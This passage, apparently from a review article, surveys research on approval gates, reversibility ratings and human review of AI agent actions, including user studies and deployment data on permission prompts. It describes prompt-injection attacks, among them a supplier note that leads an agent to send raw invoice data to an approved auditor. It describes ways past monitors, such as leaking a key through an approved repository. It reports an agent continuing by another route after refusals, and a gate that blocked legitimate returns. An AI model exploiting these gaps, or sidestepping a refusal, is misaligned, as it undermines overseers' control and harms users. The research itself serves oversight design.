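The 50.7% match does not measure accuracy. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after the AI system proposed them. At least one suggestion was wrong, because it treated a browser search as harmless when the search had an option to write the results to a file. The sample also included every tool in R1 and R2, where agreement was low. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match to about 74%.

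Some of the disagreement was about what counts as an effect. If an agent edits a shared record and the software notifies a colleague, the registry's class for the edit depends only on whether the record can be restored. A reviewer who also counts the notification may choose a higher class.

### What the classes would stop

Waghmare and Sufi also tested an approval gate on 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted the calls the gate would have paused in each run. The runs came from two sets of simulated tasks, one of which includes attacks that plant malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

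The gate uses the classes and adds a rule. Once an agent has read data, any call that could send data outside counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. The researchers compared this gate with two simpler ones.

| Gate | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
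| Classes with the additional rule | 29 | 1,904 |

The gate caught 11 more attack actions for nine more pauses, but all 11 depend on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak, which it can be if the agent puts private data in the address. When the researchers treated web pages as ordinary reading, the gate paused only 18 attack actions. The improvement therefore comes more from watching where data might go than from the five classes.

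The gate also didn't reduce the number of questions. The agent had completed 770 of the harmless runs successfully, and only 119 of those would have finished without a pause. A reviewer would have had to answer at least one request in the other 85%, which could add to fatigue.

Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their classes are accurate or that the gate reduces harm. The gate never controlled a live agent, and a real refusal could have changed what happened next. The researchers could trace only 29 of the 47 successful attacks to a particular action. Nobody reviewed the paused actions, and a reviewer with a 20% miss rate would approve about six of those 29. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them.

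### When an undo command restores the wrong thing

In the paper's recovery experiments, Waghmare and Sufi carried out actions on test files and databases, tried to undo them, and checked what was restored. These experiments don't depend on anyone's ratings.

In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly and erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

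Many programmers use Git to track versions of their files. The registry puts saving a version in R1 because a command called a soft reset can undo it. The reset worked for an ordinary version, but if the agent had saved a version while combining two lines of work, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was pending. A programmer who continued from there could save the combined work without its link to the second line. If a colleague had since saved a newer version, the reset removed that version from the branch and left the agent's in place.

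An agent that creates a database table can undo this by deleting it, but if the table numbers its rows automatically, a harmless empty internal table stays behind, so the restoration isn't exact. In a more serious case, someone had added a row to the table before it was deleted. The deletion destroyed that row but returned the database to its original state, so a test that only compared the final state with the original would count this as a perfect recovery.

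An agent can sometimes undo an action in R4 if it prepares beforehand. The database tool in the test commits each change before it returns an answer, so a later command to cancel it does nothing. But when the researchers saved the old value first, they could restore it, and a check prevented them from overwriting a later change to the same row.

Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None recovered text from a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

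Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test specific claims about recovery, so the results show that undo commands can fail but don't measure how often. They made each later change after the agent had finished, and didn't test two people writing at the same time.

### Rating a whole task

Zhai and colleagues measure the reversibility of a whole task rather than a single tool call. Their reversibility ratio is the share of the tools available for the task that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If an agent has eight tools and the only irreversible ones are two that send emails or make payments, the ratio is 0.75.

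They use it to predict how hard it will be for an agent to adapt when the user changes their mind halfway through a task. Once an agent has booked the wrong hotel, even a better planner can't avoid the cancellation fee. That cost falls only if the designers change the tools or postpone irreversible steps. Postponing the booking keeps the choice of hotel open while the user may still have something to add, which is the same reason for waiting as in Arrow and Fisher's model.

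Zhai and colleagues also claim that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions with unavoidable costs. That doesn't hold if an agent uses some tools more than others. Suppose an agent has three tools for reading and one for paying, and in 100 steps it reads 99 times and pays once. The formula gives at least 25 costly actions, but there is only one.

In one set of experiments, an agent planned events and trips with simulated tools, and the user's request changed partway through. One method returned to the point just before the first costly action that conflicted with the new request and continued from there. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. Another language model scored the two methods' results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

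### Searching for an inverse action

A tool whose effects can usually be undone may not be reversible in the current situation. *POLAR* therefore searches for a way to reverse or compensate for each proposed call, given the current state of the data. A person first writes down which actions reverse or compensate for which others, and under what conditions. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensation scores less, and an action with an irreversible outside effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks any call that scores below 0.80.

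The researchers tested the gate with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest scored lower. On the shop tasks, five of the six scored lower.

The refusals in the shop suggest why, since the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. The gate measures how hard an action is to reverse but not how likely it is to be wrong, and the rule for deciding whether to act, ask or refrain depends on both.

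The search for inverse actions may not have caused the improvement on the airline tasks either. In a separate test with one model, the full gate raised the score by 0.080. A version that accepted only exact inverses, and so blocked almost every change, raised it by 0.087. A weak model may do better by making fewer changes. *POLAR* also never carried out the inverse actions it found, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. A higher task score doesn't show that the gate prevented harm.

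### Limiting what a tool can claim

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) build reversibility into the software that runs the agent. They give each kind of effect, such as writing files or using the network, an undo ceiling, which is the strongest level of reversibility that can be declared for a tool with that effect. From strongest to weakest, the levels are read-only, reversible, reversible for the agent's own state but perhaps already seen by others, and irreversible. A tool with several kinds of effect gets the weakest of their ceilings. If a tool is declared to be more reversible than its ceiling allows, the system won't start.

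The software saves a file's old contents before a file tool writes to it, and can later restore every file the agent has changed since a chosen point. The researchers proved that a saved file comes back unchanged if Git returns what it stored. The copies last only until Git's routine clean-up removes them.

This system allows some irreversible actions without review because a person has limited their reach in advance. For example, an agent may send files to a named repository or request pages from a named website. But the limit doesn't control what the agent sends. As Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that can read a secret key can copy it into a file and send the file to an approved repository.

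The researchers tested how these restrictions affected the agent's performance on 37 computer tasks, with three attempts at each. The agent solved 27.0% of the tasks at least once when it had only tools whose actions could be undone or were limited in advance, compared with 41.7% when it had a general command line and no review.

When a second model reviewed the command-line calls, the agent solved about as many tasks as without review, but needed roughly 85% more model calls. The two models still disagreed on 2.4% of the reviewed calls. Those would have gone to a person, but the tests used a preset yes or no instead.

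| Approach | What it rates | What happens after a poor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | A call, including its details | The agent asks a person |
| Zhai and colleagues | All the tools for a task | The designer can expect changes of plan to be costly |
| *POLAR* | A call in the current state of the data | The gate refuses the call |
| Eisenach and colleagues | A tool's possible effects | A second model reviews the call, and a person settles disagreements |

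All four depend on people's written descriptions of each tool. The recovery experiments show that these descriptions can be right for an ordinary case but wrong when a merge is pending.

### Paying for reversibility

A company can often make an action reversible by preparing in advance. This is like buying an option, because the company spends resources now to be able to undo the action later, spends more if it does undo it, and can no longer undo it after a certain time.

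A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state. Suppose it costs s to take and r to restore, including any later work that the restoration erases. Let q be the chance that someone notices a mistake in time and that the restoration works. For an agent that would otherwise act without asking, the snapshot is worth taking if

s < p × q × (L − r),

where p is the chance that the action is wrong and L is the loss if nobody repairs it.

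The production change has a 1% risk of a 5,000-dollar loss. If restoring from a snapshot costs 100 dollars and works 90% of the time, the snapshot is worth up to about 44 dollars compared with making the change without one. But the agent's best choice without a snapshot was to ask a reviewer. Compared with asking, the snapshot is worth up to about 11 dollars, which is the most the company should pay for it.

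A snapshot also changes when the agent should ask for approval. These thresholds assume the reviewer described earlier, who misses 20% of wrong changes, rejects 2% of right ones and costs 5 dollars per request.

| Chance that recovery works | Average loss from a wrong change | Ask if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No snapshot | $5,000 | 0.17% |
| 50% | $2,550 | 0.34% |
| 90% | $590 | 1.5% |
| 100% | $100 | 8.5% |

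A company that assumes its backups always work would let the agent make changes with a 5% risk without asking for approval. That threshold is far too lenient if recovery works only half the time. The agent also shouldn't be able to delete the backups, since in some incidents backups were lost along with the data.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves a checkpoint before every action an agent takes. After a failure, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the problem, because going back too far loses good work and not going back far enough leaves the cause in place. It also keeps notes on what the agent learned from the failed attempt, since the agent might otherwise return to the same point and make the same mistake.

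Soft deletion hides data for a while before removing it for good. AWS similarly imposes a waiting period before deleting encryption keys. The cost of storing the hidden data usually matters less than the delay in deleting it. If the deletion was meant to remove personal data or free up space, that benefit comes later, and someone could still steal the data in the meantime.

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few users first. Suppose it starts with 5% of users, the loss is proportional to the number affected, and a fault shows up at this stage 80% of the time. The average loss from a faulty change then falls from 5,000 dollars to 1,200. If the change has a 1% chance of being faulty, the staged release saves 38 dollars on average, so it is worthwhile if making the other users wait costs less than that. A staged release also produces information, much like Tewari's pilot, whereas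 a snapshot is useful only if the company learns of the mistake in some other way before the copy expires.

Snapshots may replace few approval requests if most actions aren't suitable for them. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, agents added text to files 59 times, and only 15 of those additions met the conditions for a private backup. Allowing those 15 without approval would have removed one of the 1,904 pauses in harmless runs.

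### What a backup cannot undo

If an agent publishes a list of customers by mistake and takes it down ten minutes later, the website is restored, but anyone who downloaded the list still has it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't allow a company to lower the class of a disclosure by keeping a backup. Eisenach and colleagues similarly treat anything that has left the computer, such as a file sent to another server or a request to a website, as impossible to undo.

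People may also respond to an agent's action before anyone corrects it, and restoring a backup doesn't undo their responses. If an agent sets the price of a 900-dollar laptop to 90 dollars, staff can correct the price in seconds, but customers may already have ordered hundreds. The company then has to honour the orders or disappoint the buyers. Similarly, restoring a backup of a bank's records doesn't return a final payment.

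The loss L that remains after restoration should include these consequences. For a disclosure, L may be almost as large as it would be without a backup, so the approval threshold should stay almost as low.

A company can delay the full effect of an action that can't be undone. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, during which an agent or a person who notices a mistake can cancel them. It can also show a new price to staff before customers see it, or send a document to one recipient before sending it to a thousand.

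## Experiments and interviews with people who approve agent actions

Holding an outgoing email for ten minutes helps only if somebody notices in that time that the email is wrong. Similarly, an approval gate helps only if the reviewer notices that an action is wrong. The rule for acting, asking or refraining used invented figures for a reviewer who misses 20% of wrong actions and rejects 2% of right ones. Researchers have counted the mistakes people make at approval prompts and asked programmers how they answer such prompts at work.

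### Rules written in advance

People who tire of answering every request could set rules beforehand, such as never letting an agent delete anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people better, in an experiment with preregistered outcomes and analyses.

The participants were adults in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The session took about 11 minutes and paid $10. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

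One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model had already approved eight of the required actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

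| | Case by case | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with standing rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions. After adjustment for the action and the order of events, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than the case-by-case group's (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than the automated-review group's (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions.

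Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone. In the initial sample of 94, the standing-rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the case-by-case group (interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the extra recruits didn't produce the result. The interval is wide because only 16 people in that sample had standing rules.

The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision until the agent tried to act. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 prompted participants for a decision. Participants approved 133 of those 199, so about 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead had a person's explicit approval.

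A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two overreaching actions and no required ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there too. They didn't know which actions would come up that day, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open, as waiting does in the theory. But many of them then said yes when asked.

### Why the approval rates are not a causal comparison

When overreaching actions appeared in prompts, the case-by-case group approved 40.3% of them, the automated-review group 46.1% and the standing-rules group 66.8%. Yan does not conclude from this that writing rules made people more lenient.

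The first two groups saw a prompt for every overreaching action, but people with standing rules saw one only for actions they had set to "ask". Someone who had forbidden the assistant to read private information never got prompts about it, so the 66.8% leaves out the refusals that person would probably have given. Comparing the same seven actions across groups doesn't fix this, because the people who answered the prompts still differ.

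The main result doesn't have this flaw, since it counts all seven actions for everyone. With every automatic block counted as a refusal, 60% of the overreach in the standing-rules group still went ahead. Reading private messages went ahead for 19 of 35 people in that group (54%), compared with 35% in the case-by-case group. But the groups differed in several ways, including when people decided and how much each decision covered, so the experiment compares three complete designs and can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

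The 40.3% figure is also debatable as a miss rate, because an action counted as overreach if nobody had asked for it, and a participant may still have been glad of it. In the case-by-case group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the three approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. Some of the other approvals look more like lapses. Before the task, participants had said whether they would allow certain kinds of action. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts were for overreaching actions of a kind the same person had said they would "never" allow, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds or not been paying attention.

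If 40.3% is used as the miss rate anyway, with the case-by-case group's 6% rate of rejecting required actions, then under the rule the agent should ask for approval over a narrower range of risks. For the production change that gains 100 dollars or loses 5,000, that range is about 0.4% to 4.2%, instead of 0.17% to 8.5%.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden sequence

A reviewer can also read an approval prompt carefully and still be unable to see what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved this recipient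 and the tool is permitted, but the prompt doesn't mention the earlier step in which the agent copied the raw rows into the file.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four prompts. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second added the exact details of the call. The third also quoted the user's original restriction and listed everything the agent had done in chronological order. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around the consequence. In the example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. It linked this statement to the relevant log entries and left the decision to the reviewer.

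| Prompt | Wrong requests refused | Right requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log added | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all, and the effect of arranging them is uncertain. Wrong approvals fell by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points between the last two prompts, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. The time saving of about 5 seconds per decision is slightly better supported, with an interval from almost zero to 11 seconds. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 wrong requests with each prompt, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

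People who saw more evidence also refused more correct requests, so whether showing it is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong. With the figures for the production change and a 1% risk of a wrong request, asking a reviewer is worth about $68 with the consequence prompt and $58 with the short description. Below a risk of about 0.4%, the short description is worth more, because the extra refusals of good changes cost more than catching the extra mistakes saves. This calculation leaves out the reviewer's additional 17 seconds and assumes that people would behave the same if wrong requests were rare.

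The consequence prompt also requires software that can determine an action's consequence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which others, and it flagged 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. When they let the monitor block actions without a reviewer, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. A company with such a monitor may therefore gain more by using it to block clear violations than to write better prompts. The researchers didn't test what reviewers do when the prompt's summary is wrong.

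### When to interrupt

The timing of a question matters as well as its wording. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first bad step, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the rest. They failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials, including three in which they had expected the agent to correct itself.

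The researchers turned this pattern into a model that minimises the user's time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time is the sum of these parts:

- the time to check step j
- the chance that every step since i is right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step m that could be the first wrong one, the chance that it is, multiplied by the time to find the error, correct it, redo steps m to j and finish the task.

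If each step is right with probability a, the chance that the first error comes at the nth step after a check is a^(n−1) × (1 − a). An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and chooses each next check to minimize the expected time. When each step is right 90% of the time, ten steps in a row are all right only 35% of the time, so waiting until the end to check is wasteful.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checks placed by the model, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to think about, and 81% of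 participants preferred the checks placed by the model.

These savings depend on the agent being unreliable, since six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error. The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. If the fifth step is a final payment, a check after it comes too late. If each step is right 90% of the time, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the first four is wrong, so the check should come before the payment. The researchers suggest studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

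### Tasks with nothing at stake

In all three experiments, a wrong click had no effect outside the study, so nobody lost money or real files. This matters less for comparing prompts than for estimating how often people make mistakes. If two randomly chosen groups with nothing to lose see different prompts and one group catches more wrong requests, the prompt is a plausible reason.

Some of the failures would also happen when the stakes are higher. A person who sees only that an agent wants to send report.csv to an approved auditor can't find the raw invoice rows in the file by trying harder. Higher stakes might make that person refuse more often, but they would refuse some good requests too.

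The error rates could be too high or too low. People may read more carefully when the bank account is their own. But half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were wrong, and a reviewer who expects a mistake looks harder than one who has seen none for a month. The sessions were also short. Even the case-by-case group in Yan's experiment, which approved the least, let through 40% of the overreach in a session of about 11 minutes. Weeks of approval fatigue can't explain that result, and the experiment didn't measure how much worse the group would do after those weeks.

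Even the difference between groups can change with the stakes. People setting rules for real savings might choose "never" more often, so standing rules would block more actions than they did in the experiment.

### What programmers do at work

Programmers who use agents every day have something at stake. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

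Of the 107 respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim, and 21% approve by default. But 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% look more closely at unexpected requests. Almost all are more willing to let an agent read than to let it change something, and 56% would never grant it full administrator rights. They also consider whether a request fits the task and whether the agent is working in an isolated environment. In the terms of the theory, many apply a rough threshold that falls as the possible loss rises.

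They aren't always attentive, though. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left before a deadline, had the agent generate the code, checked that it worked and delivered it without reading it.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. This matters for systems that learn from past answers. Suppose a programmer under pressure approves fifty deletions in a test folder without reading them. If the software treats those approvals as a general preference, it will stop requesting approval for deletions, and the agent could then delete something outside the folder without the programmer's approval.

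The researchers propose that a prompt should show whether and how an action can be rolled back, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if it can't. One interviewee already relies on backups and version control when deciding about deletions. The proposal would show a reviewer how much loss would remain after a repair, which is what the rule depends on. The researchers haven't tested it, and the label would have to be accurate. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a command that normally undoes a saved version lost information when a merge was pending. A prompt that described the action as easy to undo in that situation would make a reviewer less careful when information could be lost.

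A refusal doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee denied several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. The theory assumes that a rejected action doesn't happen, so a gate needs a way to forbid the goal as well as the individual command.

These findings are self-reported by volunteers, many of them from the researchers' own networks or online forums. People may overstate how careful they are, since 70% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

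The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched agents in real time and mostly reviewed the work afterwards, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a routine command to run a setup script but not what the script would do. In 80, the agent had acted under automatic approval.

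### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them, and that this problem is more fundamental than badly designed prompts. To judge an agent's action, a person needs attention, an understanding of what the agent has done so far, and skill in the task. People keep these abilities by using them, and they get less practice as the agent does more. This leaves the supervisor least prepared for the rare case in which their judgment matters most. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 for industrial plants and called it an irony of automation.

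Several known habits make human approval less reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People become complacent when a system has worked well for a long time. They also tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it first, which is called anchoring. Someone answering a stream of routine requests falls into quick, automatic judgement and doesn't easily switch to careful thought when a dangerous request arrives.

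Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. Later agents will then produce more such plans, making careful review even harder.

Support for this argument is uneven. Researchers have known about automation bias and complacency for decades. The claim that using AI erodes skill draws partly on studies of other activities. One of these, which Mitchell and colleagues themselves call initial evidence, measured brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that applying Bainbridge's idea to overseeing software agents is an analogy that nobody has measured. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and compare them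 with people who kept doing the work themselves, but none of the experiments on approval prompts lasted longer than a single session.

### Can better prompts and fewer requests restore judgement?

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept that people judge badly because they get too many requests with too little information, and that both problems can be fixed. Some of their proposals are better tools, such as grouping related actions for review. But they argue that explanations only help people who still have the attention and skill to use them, and that an explanation can create unwarranted trust. A better prompt can't make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

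The case for better prompts is fairly strong. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers refused 45% of wrong requests with the worst prompt and 76% with the best. A change that large would be hard to explain if the reviewers had lost the ability to judge.

But more information doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies, which found that people missed errors when they read ordinary records of an agent's steps. A redesigned display increased people's confidence, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it put green check marks beside requirements the agent had not met. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every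 task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. They were already checking actively, so a prompt that only kept them busy wouldn't have helped.

The evidence for fewer requests is weaker. Tong's model of the warehouse robot suggests that people should take a rare request as a warning, and Yan's experiment offers a rough test of that idea. Overreach accounted for 7 of 18 prompts in the case-by-case group and 7 of 10 in the automated-review group, whose instructions said that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. Yet people in the automated-review group approved slightly more of the overreach. Ten prompts may have been too few for them to learn what a request meant, but a company that cuts the number of requests still can't assume that its reviewers will judge the remaining ones better.

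Sources also disagree about what a good request contains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises that a message to a reviewer should name the outcome at stake, ask a question that takes one line to answer, list the options, recommend one and explain why the system can't decide. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing any recommendation, to avoid anchoring. That takes longer, so it makes more sense for a final payment than for a routine file change. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that force them to think.

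Their other proposals don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the moment of approval. A company can limit shift lengths, rotate people between reviewing and doing the work, and keep people from approving requests they benefit from. It can also plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches.

Planting errors for reviewers to catch would provide a measured miss rate to replace the invented one in the formula. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. For the production change, the agent should refrain when the risk exceeds roughly 14% if the true miss rate is 11%, or 5% if it is 33%. The software must block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it. The planted errors should resemble real ones, and they should be rare because a reviewer who expects a test every few minutes will be more alert than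 usual.

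## Measurements of approval in deployed agents

A company that runs an agent can count how often people approve, refuse and interrupt the agent's actions, on a larger scale than any experiment. But it can't easily count the wrong actions that nobody noticed, so its figures are better evidence of what reviewers do than of how often they are right.

Anthropic's study of February 2026 draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents. Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk, autonomy and human involvement of each call. It could not reliably link these calls into sessions, so it also studied Claude Code, its own programming agent, where it can follow a task from start to finish and compare new users with experienced ones.

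### What 0.8% means in counts

The 0.8% of calls that appeared irreversible come to about 8,000 calls in the sample. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions. A reviewer could easily answer eight requests a day if software could reliably identify which calls need review.

The rate of irreversible calls probably differs a lot between agents. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and programming agents make long series of file edits that are easy to reverse. Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, so agents that make more calls have more influence on the overall rate. For an agent that reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and then pays, one call in three is an irreversible payment.

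Small classification errors also matter when the share is this low. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 calls labelled irreversible would be mistakes. Any irreversible calls it missed would raise the true figure.

Anthropic found a person involved in some way in 73% of calls. It treats this figure as an upper limit because, when its staff checked Claude's ratings, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes found a person where there was none. A person can also be involved without approving the call, and the 73% covers all calls, not just irreversible ones. If irreversible calls had the same rate of involvement, about 2,200 of the 8,000 would have had nobody involved. People may watch dangerous actions more closely, but they were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones.

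### From approving to interrupting

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between receiving a message and stopping.

Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Two other explanations Anthropic mentions are that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so every user started out approving.

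The groups may also contain different kinds of people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run.

In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

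An interruption can only stop what hasn't happened yet. If an agent is emailing 1,000 customers at one per second, a user who reacts after 20 seconds can stop the other 980 emails. If the agent sends an instant payment or runs a command that deletes a table, the action is over before the user has finished reading about it. Relying on users to interrupt therefore suits long tasks of small, repairable steps. It gives little protection against an irreversible action that takes seconds, so the agent needs to pause before taking one.

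Independent data support only part of Anthropic's account. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. They objected far more often once the agent had finished, after about 46% of prompts. A developer can still correct code at that point, but can't take back a payment.

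The two studies also disagree about whether the agent asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code does, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with the agent asking in only about 3% of turns. The volunteers in the Baumann study are early adopters who work in public, so they may not resemble Anthropic's other customers. In Anthropic's data, only 11% of Claude Code's stops were to get approval or confirmation.

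### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 engineering post, reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, but a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval.

Suppose 5% of requests are wrong. A reviewer who rejects all of these and about 2% of the right ones will approve 93% overall. A reviewer who rejects 7% of requests at random will have the same approval rate but will approve 93% of the wrong ones. To tell the two apart, a company has to know which requests were wrong.

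Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97% for individual permission requests. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users are evidently willing to say no, but a plan offers more to disagree with than a routine command does, and a user may reject a good plan just to refine it.

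Users' settings are stronger evidence that many don't want to review each command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Without an automatic reviewer, these users' commands would often run with no review.

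### A classifier in the reviewer's place

In auto mode, Claude Code sends risky actions to a classifier instead of a person. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so both run without review, as does anything the user has allowed through a narrow rule. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, because version control lets the user inspect and reverse the edits. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

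The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second examines the same information and reasons step by step before it decides. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action.

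After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, and the task continues. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends.

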